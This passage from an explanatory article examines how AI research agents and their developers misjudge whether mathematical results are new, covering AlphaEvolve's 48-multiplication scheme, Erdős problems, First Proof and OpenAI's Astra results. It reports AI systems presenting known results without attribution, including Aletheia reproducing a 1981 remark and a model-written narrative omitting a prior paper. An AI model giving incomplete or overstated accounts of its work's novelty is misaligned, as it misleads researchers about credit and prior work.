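# AI research assistants that misjudge whether a result is already known

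## What does it mean for a result to be already known?

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. With further training, it can answer questions, write code and draft proofs. A research agent runs such a model in a loop and gives it a search engine for papers, a machine to run code on and sometimes a program that checks proofs. The agent can attempt the same problem thousands of times. Such agents now propose hypotheses, prove theorems and write whole papers.

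AlphaEvolve, which the AI laboratory Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, is a fairly simple system that works in a loop (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). The user supplies a starting program and an evaluation function, which is code that scores any candidate solution. Language models propose edits to the program, and the system runs each edited version and scores it with the evaluation function. A database keeps the promising versions, which the models receive as material for the next round.

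People who publish results from such a loop usually claim that the results are new. Sometimes the claim is explicit. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's public announcement, reports trying the system on more than 50 open problems. In roughly 75% of cases it rediscovered the best solution known, "to the best of our knowledge", and in 20% it found a better one. More often the claim is implicit, because readers who see a theorem with a proof and no citation assume that the authors were the first to prove it.

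The hedge in that announcement is there because checking a proof doesn't show whether the result is new. Judging novelty requires knowledge of the prior work, which means everything others have already written, published or shown that bears on the claim. Only by looking at the prior work can anyone settle who has priority, meaning who obtained the result first.

### Grades of "known"

A result can be called "known" in at least six situations. We can illustrate most of them with a fact from school mathematics, that the first n odd numbers add up to n² (for example, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 = 3²).

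1. Someone has stated the result and proved it in print. The odd-number fact is in textbooks. Even this grade can escape notice, as when papers had already solved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public list still carried as open.
2. Someone has printed an equivalent statement in other terms. "Consecutive squares differ by consecutive odd numbers" is the same fact without any mention of a sum, and a search for the words of one version may well miss the other.
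3. The result is a special case of a more general known theorem, which is called subsumption. The formula for adding any evenly spaced sequence gives n² as soon as one puts in a first term of 1 and a step of 2.
4. The result follows at once from known ones, but nobody wrote it down. The odd numbers from 101 to 199 add up to 100² − 50² = 7,500. Perhaps no book contains that sum, and still nobody would call it a discovery.
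5. Specialists all know it and none of them has bothered to publish it. Mathematicians call this folklore.
6. Someone has it unpublished, in a notebook, a company's files or a manuscript under review.

The line between known and new is partly a convention. Nobody gets credit for discovering a result in the first two grades. Subsumption logically rules out a claim of novelty just as firmly, but it is harder to spot because someone has to see that the general theorem applies, and occasionally seeing that is the real contribution. Whether a consequence is immediate depends on the reader. A student may need a month to see what a specialist sees at a glance. Even a perfect literature search won't find a folklore result, though a short conversation with the right person would settle whether it is known. Unpublished work also counts as prior work, but an outsider usually has no way to find it.

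A piece of work can also be new in some parts and not others. The new part may be the result, the method, or only the combination of elements that others had used separately. For example, a new proof of an old theorem reaches a known result by a new method, while a routine technique that settles an open question produces a new result.

Whether AlphaEvolve was "a new method" depends on how much of the method one means. Evolutionary search and language models that write code both existed already, and Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that others had combined the two in specialised settings. They describe their advance over FunSearch, Google DeepMind's earlier system, as mostly one of scale. AlphaEvolve edits whole files where FunSearch edited a single function, and it needs thousands of model samples where FunSearch used millions. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who had reviewed FunSearch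 two years earlier, judged in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025) that the basic idea of the two systems was the same and singled out the drop in samples as the remarkable part.

Patent law makes a similar distinction. An earlier source "anticipates" an invention when that one source discloses every element of the claim. An invention is obvious when no single source does so, but a person of ordinary skill would have arrived at it from the earlier sources taken together. A theorem already in print resembles the first case, and an unwritten immediate consequence resembles the second. The analogy fits subsumption badly, because a broad earlier disclosure does not automatically anticipate a later patent claim to one narrow case, whereas a special case of a printed theorem is not a new theorem. Patent examiners' habit of judging a written claim element by element, rather than the invention as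 a whole, does carry over well.

### The kinds of error

A verdict on novelty can be wrong in either direction, and a new result can also slip by without any verdict.

| | The result is already known | The result is new |
|---|---|---|
| Someone presents it as new | false novelty claim | correct |
| Someone judges it to be known | correct | false dismissal |
| Its producer does not recognise or report it as new | no error | overlooked result |

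Whether a result is already known does not depend on how the system found it. A system that reaches a known theorem without drawing on the source where it appeared has rediscovered it independently, which can be impressive. The rediscovery becomes a false novelty claim only when someone presents the theorem as new, whether that is the system, its developers or a user.

### A worked example: 48 multiplications

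A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. The standard method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices pairs each row of the first with each column of the second. For each of the 16 pairings, it multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds the results, so it takes 64 multiplications in total. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His formulas still work when the entries are smaller matrices instead of numbers, so they also apply to a 4×4 matrix treated as a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks. This takes seven block products of seven multiplications each, or 49 multiplications.

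Novikov and colleagues announced that AlphaEvolve had led to a procedure for multiplying two 4×4 complex-valued matrices (whose entries may involve √−1) using 48 multiplications. They called it the "first improvement, after 56 years, over Strassen's algorithm in this setting".

Saving one multiplication out of 49 matters because the algorithm is recursive. It cuts a huge matrix into blocks, cuts those into smaller blocks, and so on, saving multiplications at each level. For N×N matrices, Strassen's 49 multiplications lead to a number of operations that grows roughly as N^2.807, and using 48 lowers the exponent to about 2.792. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026) gives the best bound on the exponent as about 2.371, but the methods that achieve it are faster only for astronomically large matrices.

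Was 48 new? As a bare statement that 48 multiplications suffice for two 4×4 complex matrices, no. It was 57 years old. A post on MaplePrimes, a forum for users of the Maple algebra software, made this point about a week after the announcement: *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* traces the count to a 1968 paper by Shmuel Winograd. Winograd's trick rests on an identity that anyone can check by expanding the brackets:

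a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

The right side has three multiplications and the left side has only two, but a₁a₂ involves only the row from A, so we can compute it once and reuse it for every column of B. Similarly, we can reuse b₁b₂ for every row of A. For 4×4 matrices, each row and each column needs two such products, which makes 8 for the rows and 8 for the columns. Each of the 16 entries in the answer then needs two mixed products, which adds 32 and brings the total to 48. The general count in *Fast Matrix Multiplication and Symbolic Computation* (2016), 0.5n³ + n², also gives 48 for n = 4.

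Abraham Waksman improved on this in 1970 with a method that needs 46 multiplications. It requires division by 2, which is possible with complex numbers. Rosowski (2019), in *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm*, removed the need for division. Rosowski's theorem covers the product of an l×n and an n×m matrix for any even n, in n(lm + l + m − 1)/2 multiplications. With all three sizes equal to 4, that is 4 × 23 / 2 = 46. The general theorem therefore subsumes the 4×4 result, but the theorem's statement doesn't include the term "4×4", so a search for it could easily miss the theorem.

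Specialists nevertheless continued to treat Strassen's 49 as the number to beat, because they wanted a scheme that could be applied recursively to blocks, and Winograd's and Waksman's cannot be. Those schemes use products such as (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁), whose expansion contains the term b₂a₂ where the answer needs a₂b₂. The two terms are equal for real or complex numbers but generally not for blocks, since the product of two matrices depends on their order. Strassen's scheme works on blocks because it is bilinear, meaning that in every product the left factor comes only from A and the right factor only from B, so no terms need to be reordered.

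Much therefore depends on what "in this setting" means. If it means bilinear schemes, the earlier results of Winograd and Waksman don't apply. Elsewhere, the white paper uses the specialists' term "rank", which here means the number of products in a bilinear scheme. The MaplePrimes post objects to the white paper's sentence about algorithms of rank below 49 because readers may take it for a statement about multiplications in general. An expert would have read the sentence correctly, but almost no one else would have.

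Even on the expert's reading, an earlier paper claims the result. Kaporin (2024), in *Finding complex-valued solutions of Brent equations using nonlinear least squares*, reported a scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices with "48 bilinear multiplications". The journal accepted the paper on 31 May 2024, almost a year before Google DeepMind's announcement. A second paper, *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations*, accepted that July, lists the same count. The Brent equations are the conditions that the coefficients of any bilinear scheme for multiplying matrices must satisfy, so solving them is the same task as finding such a scheme. Neither title contains the words "matrix multiplication", though both abstracts do.

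Kaporin's priority could be questioned because Kaporin solved the equations numerically. The second paper's reference list points to a separate check that the scheme is "exact up to the floating point tolerance", meaning up to the rounding error of computer arithmetic. AlphaEvolve's scheme has exact coefficients, involving ½ and √−1, so one could defend the narrower claim that it was the first exact scheme of this kind. Google DeepMind did not word its claim that way in the announcement, and Moran and colleagues simply treat Kaporin's scheme as an algorithm over the complex numbers with 48 multiplications.

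AlphaEvolve's particular scheme was new and turned out to be useful, even though a complex bilinear scheme with 48 multiplications was already known. Davis had doubted that the result was practical, because multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications. Someone with real matrices would therefore need between 50 and 144 real multiplications, depending on how many of the 48 involve complex numbers. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) removed that difficulty within weeks in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. They found a change of coordinates that turns AlphaEvolve's scheme into an equivalent one with only rational coefficients. Moran and colleagues then proved that no such change can make Kaporin's scheme real. The two schemes are therefore not equivalent, since otherwise Kaporin's would also have a rational version.

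A claim to have found the "fastest" way to multiply 4×4 matrices would also need evidence beyond the number of multiplications, because additions take time too. According to the MaplePrimes post, AlphaEvolve's scheme used 1,264 additions before any simplification, compared with 318 for the 4×4 version of Strassen's. By September 2026, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) had a version with 48 multiplications and 204 other operations, but it does not claim a measured gain in speed.

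AlphaEvolve's evaluation function scored how well a candidate solved the given problem, not whether someone had already found a scheme with 48 multiplications. The claim to be first came from the developers, who repeated it in the abstract that Novikov and colleagues posted in June 2025. Others have since repeated it. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, which poses the search for a scheme with 47 as an open problem, credits AlphaEvolve with the first complex scheme of rank 48, as does *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). The MaplePrimes post, written to correct the record, takes 49 as the previous best for bilinear schemes and does not mention Kaporin. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) do mention the earlier result in a footnote to their follow-up paper, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*. They note that someone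 had previously announced "a similar result" that requires complex numbers.

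## How have AI systems presented known mathematics as new?

Most of the documented cases come from erdosproblems.com, a list of mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős (1913–1996). Erdős left many hundreds of questions scattered over decades of papers, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten. He started the list for his own use in early 2023. By 2026 it held 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, and it had become an informal benchmark for mathematical AI.

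Each problem on Bloom's site has a status, and much of the trouble comes from the word "open", which there means that Bloom doesn't know of a solution, rather than the usual meaning that nobody has solved the problem. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) quotes a similar reading, that at least one professional mathematician looked online for a published solution and didn't find one.

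### Ten "unsolved" problems in October 2025

The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney had been trying out ChatGPT to check the literature. When he entered problem 339, it returned a reference to an existing solution. He then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, and together they used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven, Scientific American reported.

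eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes how the account of this work changed from one person to the next. The first post sounded modest. Sellke then wrote that GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, next wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them open for decades. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers he personally didn't know about. Weil deleted his post.

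GPT-5 returned published papers as answers to the problems, which amounts to correctly judging that the answers were known. Sellke's phrase was also accurate, at least for readers who knew what "open" meant on that site. Weil introduced the false claim of novelty when he changed "listed as open" to "previously unsolved". The slip is easy to understand, because "found solutions" can mean working out proofs or locating them in the literature. The Decoder is more critical of Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, who it says knew what GPT-5 had contributed and used the ambiguous phrase anyway.

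Some of the coverage then accused the model of copying, although a search tool that returns a paper with its author's name hasn't copied it, and finding lost papers is useful in itself. Landymore, in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete "Embarrassing" Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*, wrote that ChatGPT seemed to have copied "someone else's homework".

### Aletheia and the 700 problems

From 2 to 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran the research agent Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then marked as open. Aletheia is built on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Google's language model designed for long reasoning, and includes a verifier that checks candidate proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. Feng and Trinh's team published the results, including the failures, in January 2026.

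| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's verifier passed as possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that human graders could mark as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the problem Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new, in January 2026 | 5 |
| Already known, in January 2026 | 8 |

Twelve of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade, for example because the question was open-ended. Of the remaining 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed. Most of the graders weren't specialists in the relevant areas, so they first quickly narrowed the answers to 27 candidates. A smaller group of experts then checked those carefully, and wrote to outside specialists when a proof was right but nobody could tell whether it was new.

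In the 50 cases that account for the drop from 63 to 13, Aletheia proved something true but read the question in a way that Erdős can't have intended, which often made it trivial. Sometimes the statement was garbled on the site or in Erdős's own paper. More often Aletheia, which hadn't been given the site's definitions, chose the wrong one of a technical term's two legitimate meanings. The drop therefore has little to do with prior work.

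Feng and colleagues sort the 13 survivors into four categories. In the revised version of 5 February 2026 they are as follows.

- **Autonomous resolution** (problems 652 and 1051): Aletheia found the first correct solution, as far as the team could tell.
- **Partial AI solution** (654 and 1040): the problem has several parts, and Aletheia was apparently the first to solve one of them.
- **Independent rediscovery** (397, 659, 935 and 1089): Aletheia worked out a correct solution, and human checkers later found one in the literature.
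- **Literature identification** (333, 591, 705, 992 and 1105): Aletheia itself pointed to a published or circulated solution.

That makes four apparently new results and nine known ones, compared with five and eight in the January version. Aletheia identified the earlier solution in five of the nine known cases. In the other four it offered its own proof, which would have passed as new if people had not discovered that the result was known. The abstract gives the system too much credit by describing all nine as "identification of previous solutions in the existing literature".

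The team nearly published more false novelty claims than that. At one stage it counted nine new solutions. The count fell as the team searched the literature, again when outside experts saw the solutions privately, and again after publication. None of the nine was dropped because of a mathematical error, so the team's initial judgment of novelty was wrong in at least five of the nine cases.

Feng and colleagues call the last stage of their project its "lengthiest and most arduous step." In that stage, they checked whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. Experts found it harder to establish that a result was new than that it was true. Proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step, wouldn't have made the literature search any easier.

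Problem 935 was the one that moved between versions. It concerns the "powerful part" of a number, which is what remains after removing every prime factor that occurs only once. (For 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, the powerful part is 72.) One of its questions is whether the powerful part of n(n+1)(n+2), divided by n², can be arbitrarily large. Aletheia showed that it can. The equation x² − 8y² = 1 has infinitely many whole-number solutions, and each gives two consecutive numbers, 8y² and x², whose prime factors are all repeated, such as 8 and 9 or 288 and 289. If n = 8y², these two numbers contribute about n² to the powerful part, so it's enough to choose solutions for which n + 2 is divisible by the square of a large prime.

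After the paper appeared, the mathematician Wouter van Doorn noticed that problem 367 on the same website asks almost the same question. He had posted the same construction in a comment there on 20 November 2025, twelve days before Aletheia's run began, so the result was not new, although the site listed Aletheia's problem as open. The team checked the logs, found that Aletheia had not opened that page, and noted that the comment was too recent to be in the underlying model's training data. This is unusually good evidence that Aletheia did not take the solution from van Doorn. It may still have drawn on older sources, because the argument is well known to experts and the team considers it to be at the level of a graduate exercise.

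The team thinks none of the four remaining solutions would make a research paper by itself, and that some are student exercises given the existing literature. The solution to 652 follows immediately from published results. The team rates 1051 slightly higher, calling it "slightly non-trivial", and later generalised it in a separate paper with human collaborators. They describe their classification as an upper bound on novelty, since further searching can only turn up more prior work.

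### Problem 397: an exam question

Two of the rediscoveries are simple enough to follow in full, and they show how different the hiding places can be.

The number of ways to choose exactly half of 2m objects is called a central binomial coefficient. We can write it as C(m), so that C(1) = 2, C(2) = 6, C(3) = 20 and C(4) = 70. Problem 397 asks whether there are only finitely many ways for a product of some of these numbers to equal a product of others, with no number used twice. Aletheia answered that there are infinitely many, because for every whole number k from 3 upwards

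C(k) × C(2k−2) × C(8k²−8k+2) = C(k−1) × C(2k) × C(8k²−8k+1).

For k = 3 this is C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49). The two small factors multiply to 20 × 70 = 1,400 on the left and 6 × 924 = 5,544 on the right, so the left side is short by a factor of 99/25. The large factors make up the difference, because C(x) is always 2(2x−1)/x times C(x−1), and for x = 50 this ratio is 198/50, or 99/25. In general the left side is short by a factor of (4k−1)(4k−3)/(2k−1)², which equals 2(2x−1)/x exactly when x = 2(2k−1)², or 8k²−8k+2.

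While the DeepMind team was still checking its results, other people got the same counterexample using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro together with Aristotle, Harmonic's system for writing proofs in Lean. Someone then recognised the problem as essentially Problem 3 from the first day of a 2012 test that China used to select its team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. One commenter had complained that it was "too easy" on the forum where the exam question was posted.

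A mathematician searching journals for earlier work on an Erdős problem wouldn't normally check olympiad training material, but language models may well have been trained on a lot of it. Feng and colleagues had internal logs that would have dated their solution before the one from GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, but they said they were content to give up priority, and by then there was little left to claim.

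### Problem 1089: a remark in passing

Any large enough set of points in d-dimensional space has at least n different distances between its points. Problem 1089 is to find how many points are needed, and in particular whether that number, divided by dⁿ⁻¹, approaches a limit as d grows.

Aletheia found that the limit exists and equals 1/(n−1)! by using an upper and a lower bound. With s = n − 1, the question is how large a set of points in d dimensions can be if it has at most s different distances. A theorem published by Bannai, Bannai and Stanton in 1983 limits such a set to "d+s choose s" points. The lower bound comes from the lists of d+1 zeros and ones that contain exactly s ones. There are "d+1 choose s" of these lists, they fit into d dimensions, and only s different distances occur between them. (With s = 2 and d = 3, they are the six corners of an octahedron, where two corners are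 either one edge apart or directly opposite.) Both bounds grow like dˢ/s! for large d, so the limit must be 1/s!.

The experts eventually found the answer in Remark 3(ii) of a 1981 paper by Bannai and Bannai, who seem not to have known that they were answering a question of Erdős, so a search for his name would not have found it. But Aletheia had cited the paper's 1983 sequel, whose title ends in "II", a clue that an earlier paper existed. According to its reasoning log, Aletheia mentioned the sequel many times but never opened the earlier paper. The team's definition makes this an independent rediscovery, but they think it is very likely a case of "subconscious plagiarism", their term for an AI reproducing knowledge from its training without attribution.

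### Why it kept happening

Other problems went through the same cycle of announcement and correction around the turn of the year. Problem 333 drew attention on social media as supposedly the first Erdős problem that an AI, GPT-5.2 Pro, had solved entirely by itself. The DeepMind team could correct this quickly because Aletheia had already found the answer in the literature. The answer follows directly from a theorem that Erdős and D. J. Newman published in 1977, before Erdős asked the question. People also announced an AI-assisted solution to Problem 1026 as new, but the existing literature already covered the result.

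Problem 281 is less clear-cut. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof that the mathematician Terence Tao called "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem. The Decoder reported that an earlier solution then surfaced, though Tao found the AI's proof "rather different". The result was therefore known, but the proof was probably new. Feng and colleagues list 281 among the redundant results in their text, but still count it as a novel autonomous solution in a table in the same version.

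Feng and colleagues note that mathematicians don't usually find their theorems already in print this often. They attribute the difference to the kind of problem that AI systems were solving, with solutions so simple that they would have attracted no attention coming from a human. A simple answer to a neglected question is also the kind of thing that somebody proves in passing, puts in a remark or an exam, and never connects with Erdős. If that is right, the systems reproduced known results because they solved the easiest problems on the list, and people had already solved a disproportionate share of the easiest problems marked "open".

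The explanation fits the evidence well, but it makes it less certain that the remaining results are new. The team finds it plausible that people also discovered all of them years ago, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, and never thought them worth publishing.

### What Tao's wiki recorded

Tao set up a public wiki to track AI work on Erdős problems. To account for uncertainty about prior work, it groups solutions to which people contributed little by whether no comparable literature is known, some was found afterwards, or some was known from the start. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Tao co-authored, counted the entries. The wiki is no longer updated, and its last data are from 30 June 2026.

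| Comparable literature | Problems |
|---|---|
| None identified | 57 |
| Identified after the AI's solution | 24 |
| Known beforehand | 37 |

If no problem appears in both of the first two rows, there were 81 problems for which the AI's solution had no known counterpart at first, and for 24 of them, about 30%, one later turned up. This figure is rough because the wiki's categories can overlap, contributors chose what to include, and the entries mix full solutions with partial, unverified and incorrect ones. If anything, it understates the problem, because an entry leaves the first group when someone finds an earlier paper, and unsuccessful searches can't move it back.

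The proportion of AI solutions that were already in the literature seems to have been much higher at the beginning. When GPT-5.2 Pro solved problem 728 in January 2026, Tao called it a milestone partly because nobody had found the result in the literature, whereas in most previous cases a solution had later turned up, though he noted similar results with similar proofs. Stronger models and more careful announcements probably both contributed to the improvement since then, but the wiki's counts can't separate their effects.

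The wiki also lists 77 problems for which people used AI to search for prior or related work, more than it lists with a standalone AI solution without known precedent.

### First Proof: when the experts thought it was unpublished

One way to avoid the weaknesses of Bloom's list is to use questions whose answers have never been public. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians tried this with ten questions from their own research that they had never shared publicly (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026). They posted their answers in encrypted form so that everyone could compare answers a week later.

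The organisers also ran language models on the ten questions, and the models produced a confident proof for each. Only the proofs for the ninth and tenth problems were correct, and a proof nearly identical to the one for the ninth already existed, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. A web archive also held a sketch of the proof for the first problem, from the site of Martin Hairer, one of the organisers.

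One of the two problems the models got right had a known answer. That doesn't show that the models copied it, and the first problem is a reason for caution, since the models failed to complete that proof even though a sketch was available. The organisers themselves made the mistake about novelty. They were specialists asking about their own areas, with the proof in front of them, and had far better reason than Bloom to think they would know of any earlier version, but they still missed one.

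OpenAI entered First Proof with an internal model that was still in training and had some human guidance. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lists five proofs as having a high chance of being correct, for problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, and withdraws an earlier claim about problem 2. The post says that problems 9 and 10 were the first the model solved, the same two that the organisers' models got right. It doesn't mention the earlier proof for problem 9. Because of that proof, at most four of the five arguments were previously unpublished.

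By the third batch of problems, First Proof's organisers were scoring attribution separately from correctness and exposition, so a correct proof no longer automatically received credit for handling its sources properly.

### Problems too famous to have a forgotten solution

By the spring of 2026, Bloom was tired of hearing that Erdős problems were trivialities nobody had bothered to try. On 16 April he posted a list of ten that mathematicians had worked hard on for decades. About a month later, an internal OpenAI model solved one of them, the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946.

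The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 such pairs. Erdős did slightly better with a suitably scaled square grid, which gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could keep producing n^(1+ε) pairs for a fixed ε above zero. The OpenAI model constructed arrangements that produce this many pairs for arbitrarily large n. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the proof in which ε can be about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is tiny but enough to refute the conjecture because any fixed positive ε does so.

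It's hard to see how the disproof of the unit distance conjecture could also have been known. Problem 1089 could have an unnoticed answer because few people cared about it. But Erdős referred to the unit distance problem at least 14 times in his writings and offered $500 for a solution. Noga Alon, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, thinks everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. Most of them also believed the conjecture was true, so a published disproof would have been major news. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation, and that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to that standard.

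In the same spring, an amateur with a ChatGPT subscription also obtained a solution to a 60-year-old Erdős problem from a single prompt. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* reported that the method, too, seemed to be new for problems of that type. The timeline in Liu (2026), *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, then lists a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. The Riemann hypothesis was well known to be open, so no literature search was needed to check this.

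It is easier to tell whether a famous problem has already been solved, but AI systems now also work through long lists of obscure ones, where known results can still be mistaken for new ones. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of 50 claims to have resolved open problems with AI, 14 of them related to Erdős, warns that some may later prove to overlap with prior work. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems for testing AI systems, reported in October 2026 that it had removed a question whose answer was already in the literature. The question came from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running list of open problems in group theory.

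## What if the theorem is new but its key ideas are not?

A proof can settle an open problem and still contain ideas that other people published first. Readers assume that an uncited step is the authors' own, so a missing citation can falsely imply that a step is new even when the theorem is. Several disputes of this kind arose between August and October 2026, but nobody showed in any of them that the final result was already known.

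### What OpenAI published in August

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results by an internal version of Astra, its next major model. The announcement, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, put the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. It described the problems as ones that "have seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". The release had several parts, and different people and models wrote them:

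- Astra found the mathematical arguments and later translated each one into Lean.
- People at OpenAI used the same model to turn the arguments into a manuscript, OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, with introductions and reference lists.
- A model that had read Astra's reasoning and the finished papers wrote a narrative of the discoveries, OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together*.
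- The company wrote the announcement.

A mistake about prior work could enter at any of these stages, and the two main disputes over the August results involve different ones.

### A lower ceiling on sphere packing

The first result concerns how densely equal balls can fill space without overlapping. In three dimensions, the best arrangement fills about 74% of space. Mathematicians also study the question in 1,000 dimensions, where a ball is the set of all points within a fixed distance of a centre. They know the exact answer in only a few dimensions, including 8 and 24. For the rest, they prove ceilings, densities that no packing can exceed.

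In 1978, Kabatianskii and Levenshtein proved a general ceiling in d dimensions that shrinks roughly as 2^(−0.5991d). Later work improved it only by factors that matter less and less as d grows. Astra lowered it to roughly 2^(−0.6044d), which is about 40 times lower in 1,000 dimensions if we ignore the slower-growing factors.

The new ceiling comes from a method that Dmitry Gorbachev and, independently, Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies developed in the early 2000s. The method uses a function f that depends only on the distance from a central point and meets two conditions. It must be zero or negative at every distance of at least one ball's diameter, since the centres of two balls can't be closer than that. Its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves, must never be negative. Every such function gives a ceiling proportional to f(0)/f̂(0), so the aim is to make this ratio small.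 It is hard to control f and f̂ at once because changing f in one place changes f̂ everywhere.

The Mellin transform makes the relation between f and f̂ much simpler. It adds up the values of a function over all distances r, with weights that depend on a number z:

M[f](z) = ∫ f(r) r^(z−1) dr, with r running from 0 to infinity.

For functions that depend only on distance, the transforms of f and f̂ satisfy

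M[f̂](z) = π^(d/2 − z) × Γ(z/2) / Γ((d − z)/2) × M[f](d − z),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. After a Mellin transform, then, passing from f to f̂ only means replacing z with d − z and multiplying by an explicit factor.

The proof applies this formula to a function g built from any suitable f. This g is the negative of its own Fourier transform, equals zero at the centre and is never negative beyond some radius R. A smaller R means a lower ceiling. The positive and negative parts of g cancel exactly, so the negative part makes up half of g's total absolute size, and it lies entirely within R. Astra used the reflection formula to show that when d is large, almost none of g can lie within a radius noticeably smaller than √d/π. R therefore can't be much smaller than √d/π, which limits the whole method. Astra then modified the Mellin transform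 of a bell curve to construct functions that come as close to this limit as one likes.

Even the value of the limit wasn't new, as OpenAI acknowledges in the manuscript. Cohn and four colleagues had conjectured it in 2020, and Astra supplied the proof.

### The 2016 paper that OpenAI didn't cite

Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, recognised the Mellin step. *Some properties of optimal functions for sphere packing in dimensions 8 and 24* (Cohn and Miller, 2016) discusses the Mellin transforms of the best possible functions in those two dimensions in part of Section 5. On 3 August, in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, Miller (2026) objected that OpenAI had presented the step as its first innovation without citing the earlier paper. When he searched Google for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform", the 2016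 paper came up first, though an hour later OpenAI's posting ranked above it.

Miller's page references match the model-written narrative, where the step appears near the top of the second page. The only sources given there are a textbook and an online library of mathematical functions. In the manuscript, OpenAI treats the formula as standard mathematics and cites the same two sources. The manuscript lists two other papers that Miller co-wrote, but not the one from 2016. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that the proof presented the argument as its own. That is too strong, because OpenAI didn't claim to have discovered the formula, but it didn't mention that Cohn and Miller had already applied it to functions of exactly this kind.

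Miller was sure that OpenAI had trained its models on the paper, and asked what else could explain the similarity between the passages. Two people who apply the same textbook formula to the same kind of function will write similar passages, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Astra took the step from Cohn and Miller. But this doesn't show that Astra found the step independently, since the paper had been public for ten years.

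Cohn and Miller were studying unexplained patterns in particular values of the transform in dimensions 8 and 24, whereas Astra used it to find out what happens as the dimension grows without limit. The new density ceiling also doesn't depend on the Mellin argument, because the second chapter of OpenAI's manuscript reaches the same ceiling through bounds on how many points fit on a sphere if they must stay at least a certain angle apart. The Mellin argument adds the proof that the Cohn–Elkies method can't produce a better ceiling.

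Nobody had misjudged the novelty of the theorem, and Miller wrote that it deeply impressed him. The valid complaint is that a citation was missing, which implied at most a small false claim of novelty. The omission was still a failure, because the relevant literature is small and the search was easy. Miller regards it as research misconduct, which is a separate question about credit. On 16 August he added that OpenAI still hadn't replied to him.

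### A group that is not sofic

A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if reshufflings of finite sets can approximate every finite part of its multiplication table as closely as one likes.

The idea of a sofic group goes back to Mikhail Gromov in 1999, and Benjamin Weiss then asked whether every countable group is sofic. For more than 25 years nobody could find a countable group that wasn't, until Astra constructed one.

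The proof depends on two earlier theorems, which the Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest described in a news item about the result. Gábor Kun, who works at the institute, proved the first in a 2016 paper. It concerns groups with a form of rigidity called property (T). If a finite network approximates such a group, negligible changes can split the network into expanders, which are networks so well connected that cutting off a large piece breaks many links. Kun and Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology proved the second theorem in 2019. It applies when the approximation is a single expander and a second group commutes with the rigid one, meaning that the order of operations from the two groups doesn't matter. In that case, finite groups can exactly reproduce every finite part of the second group's multiplication table.

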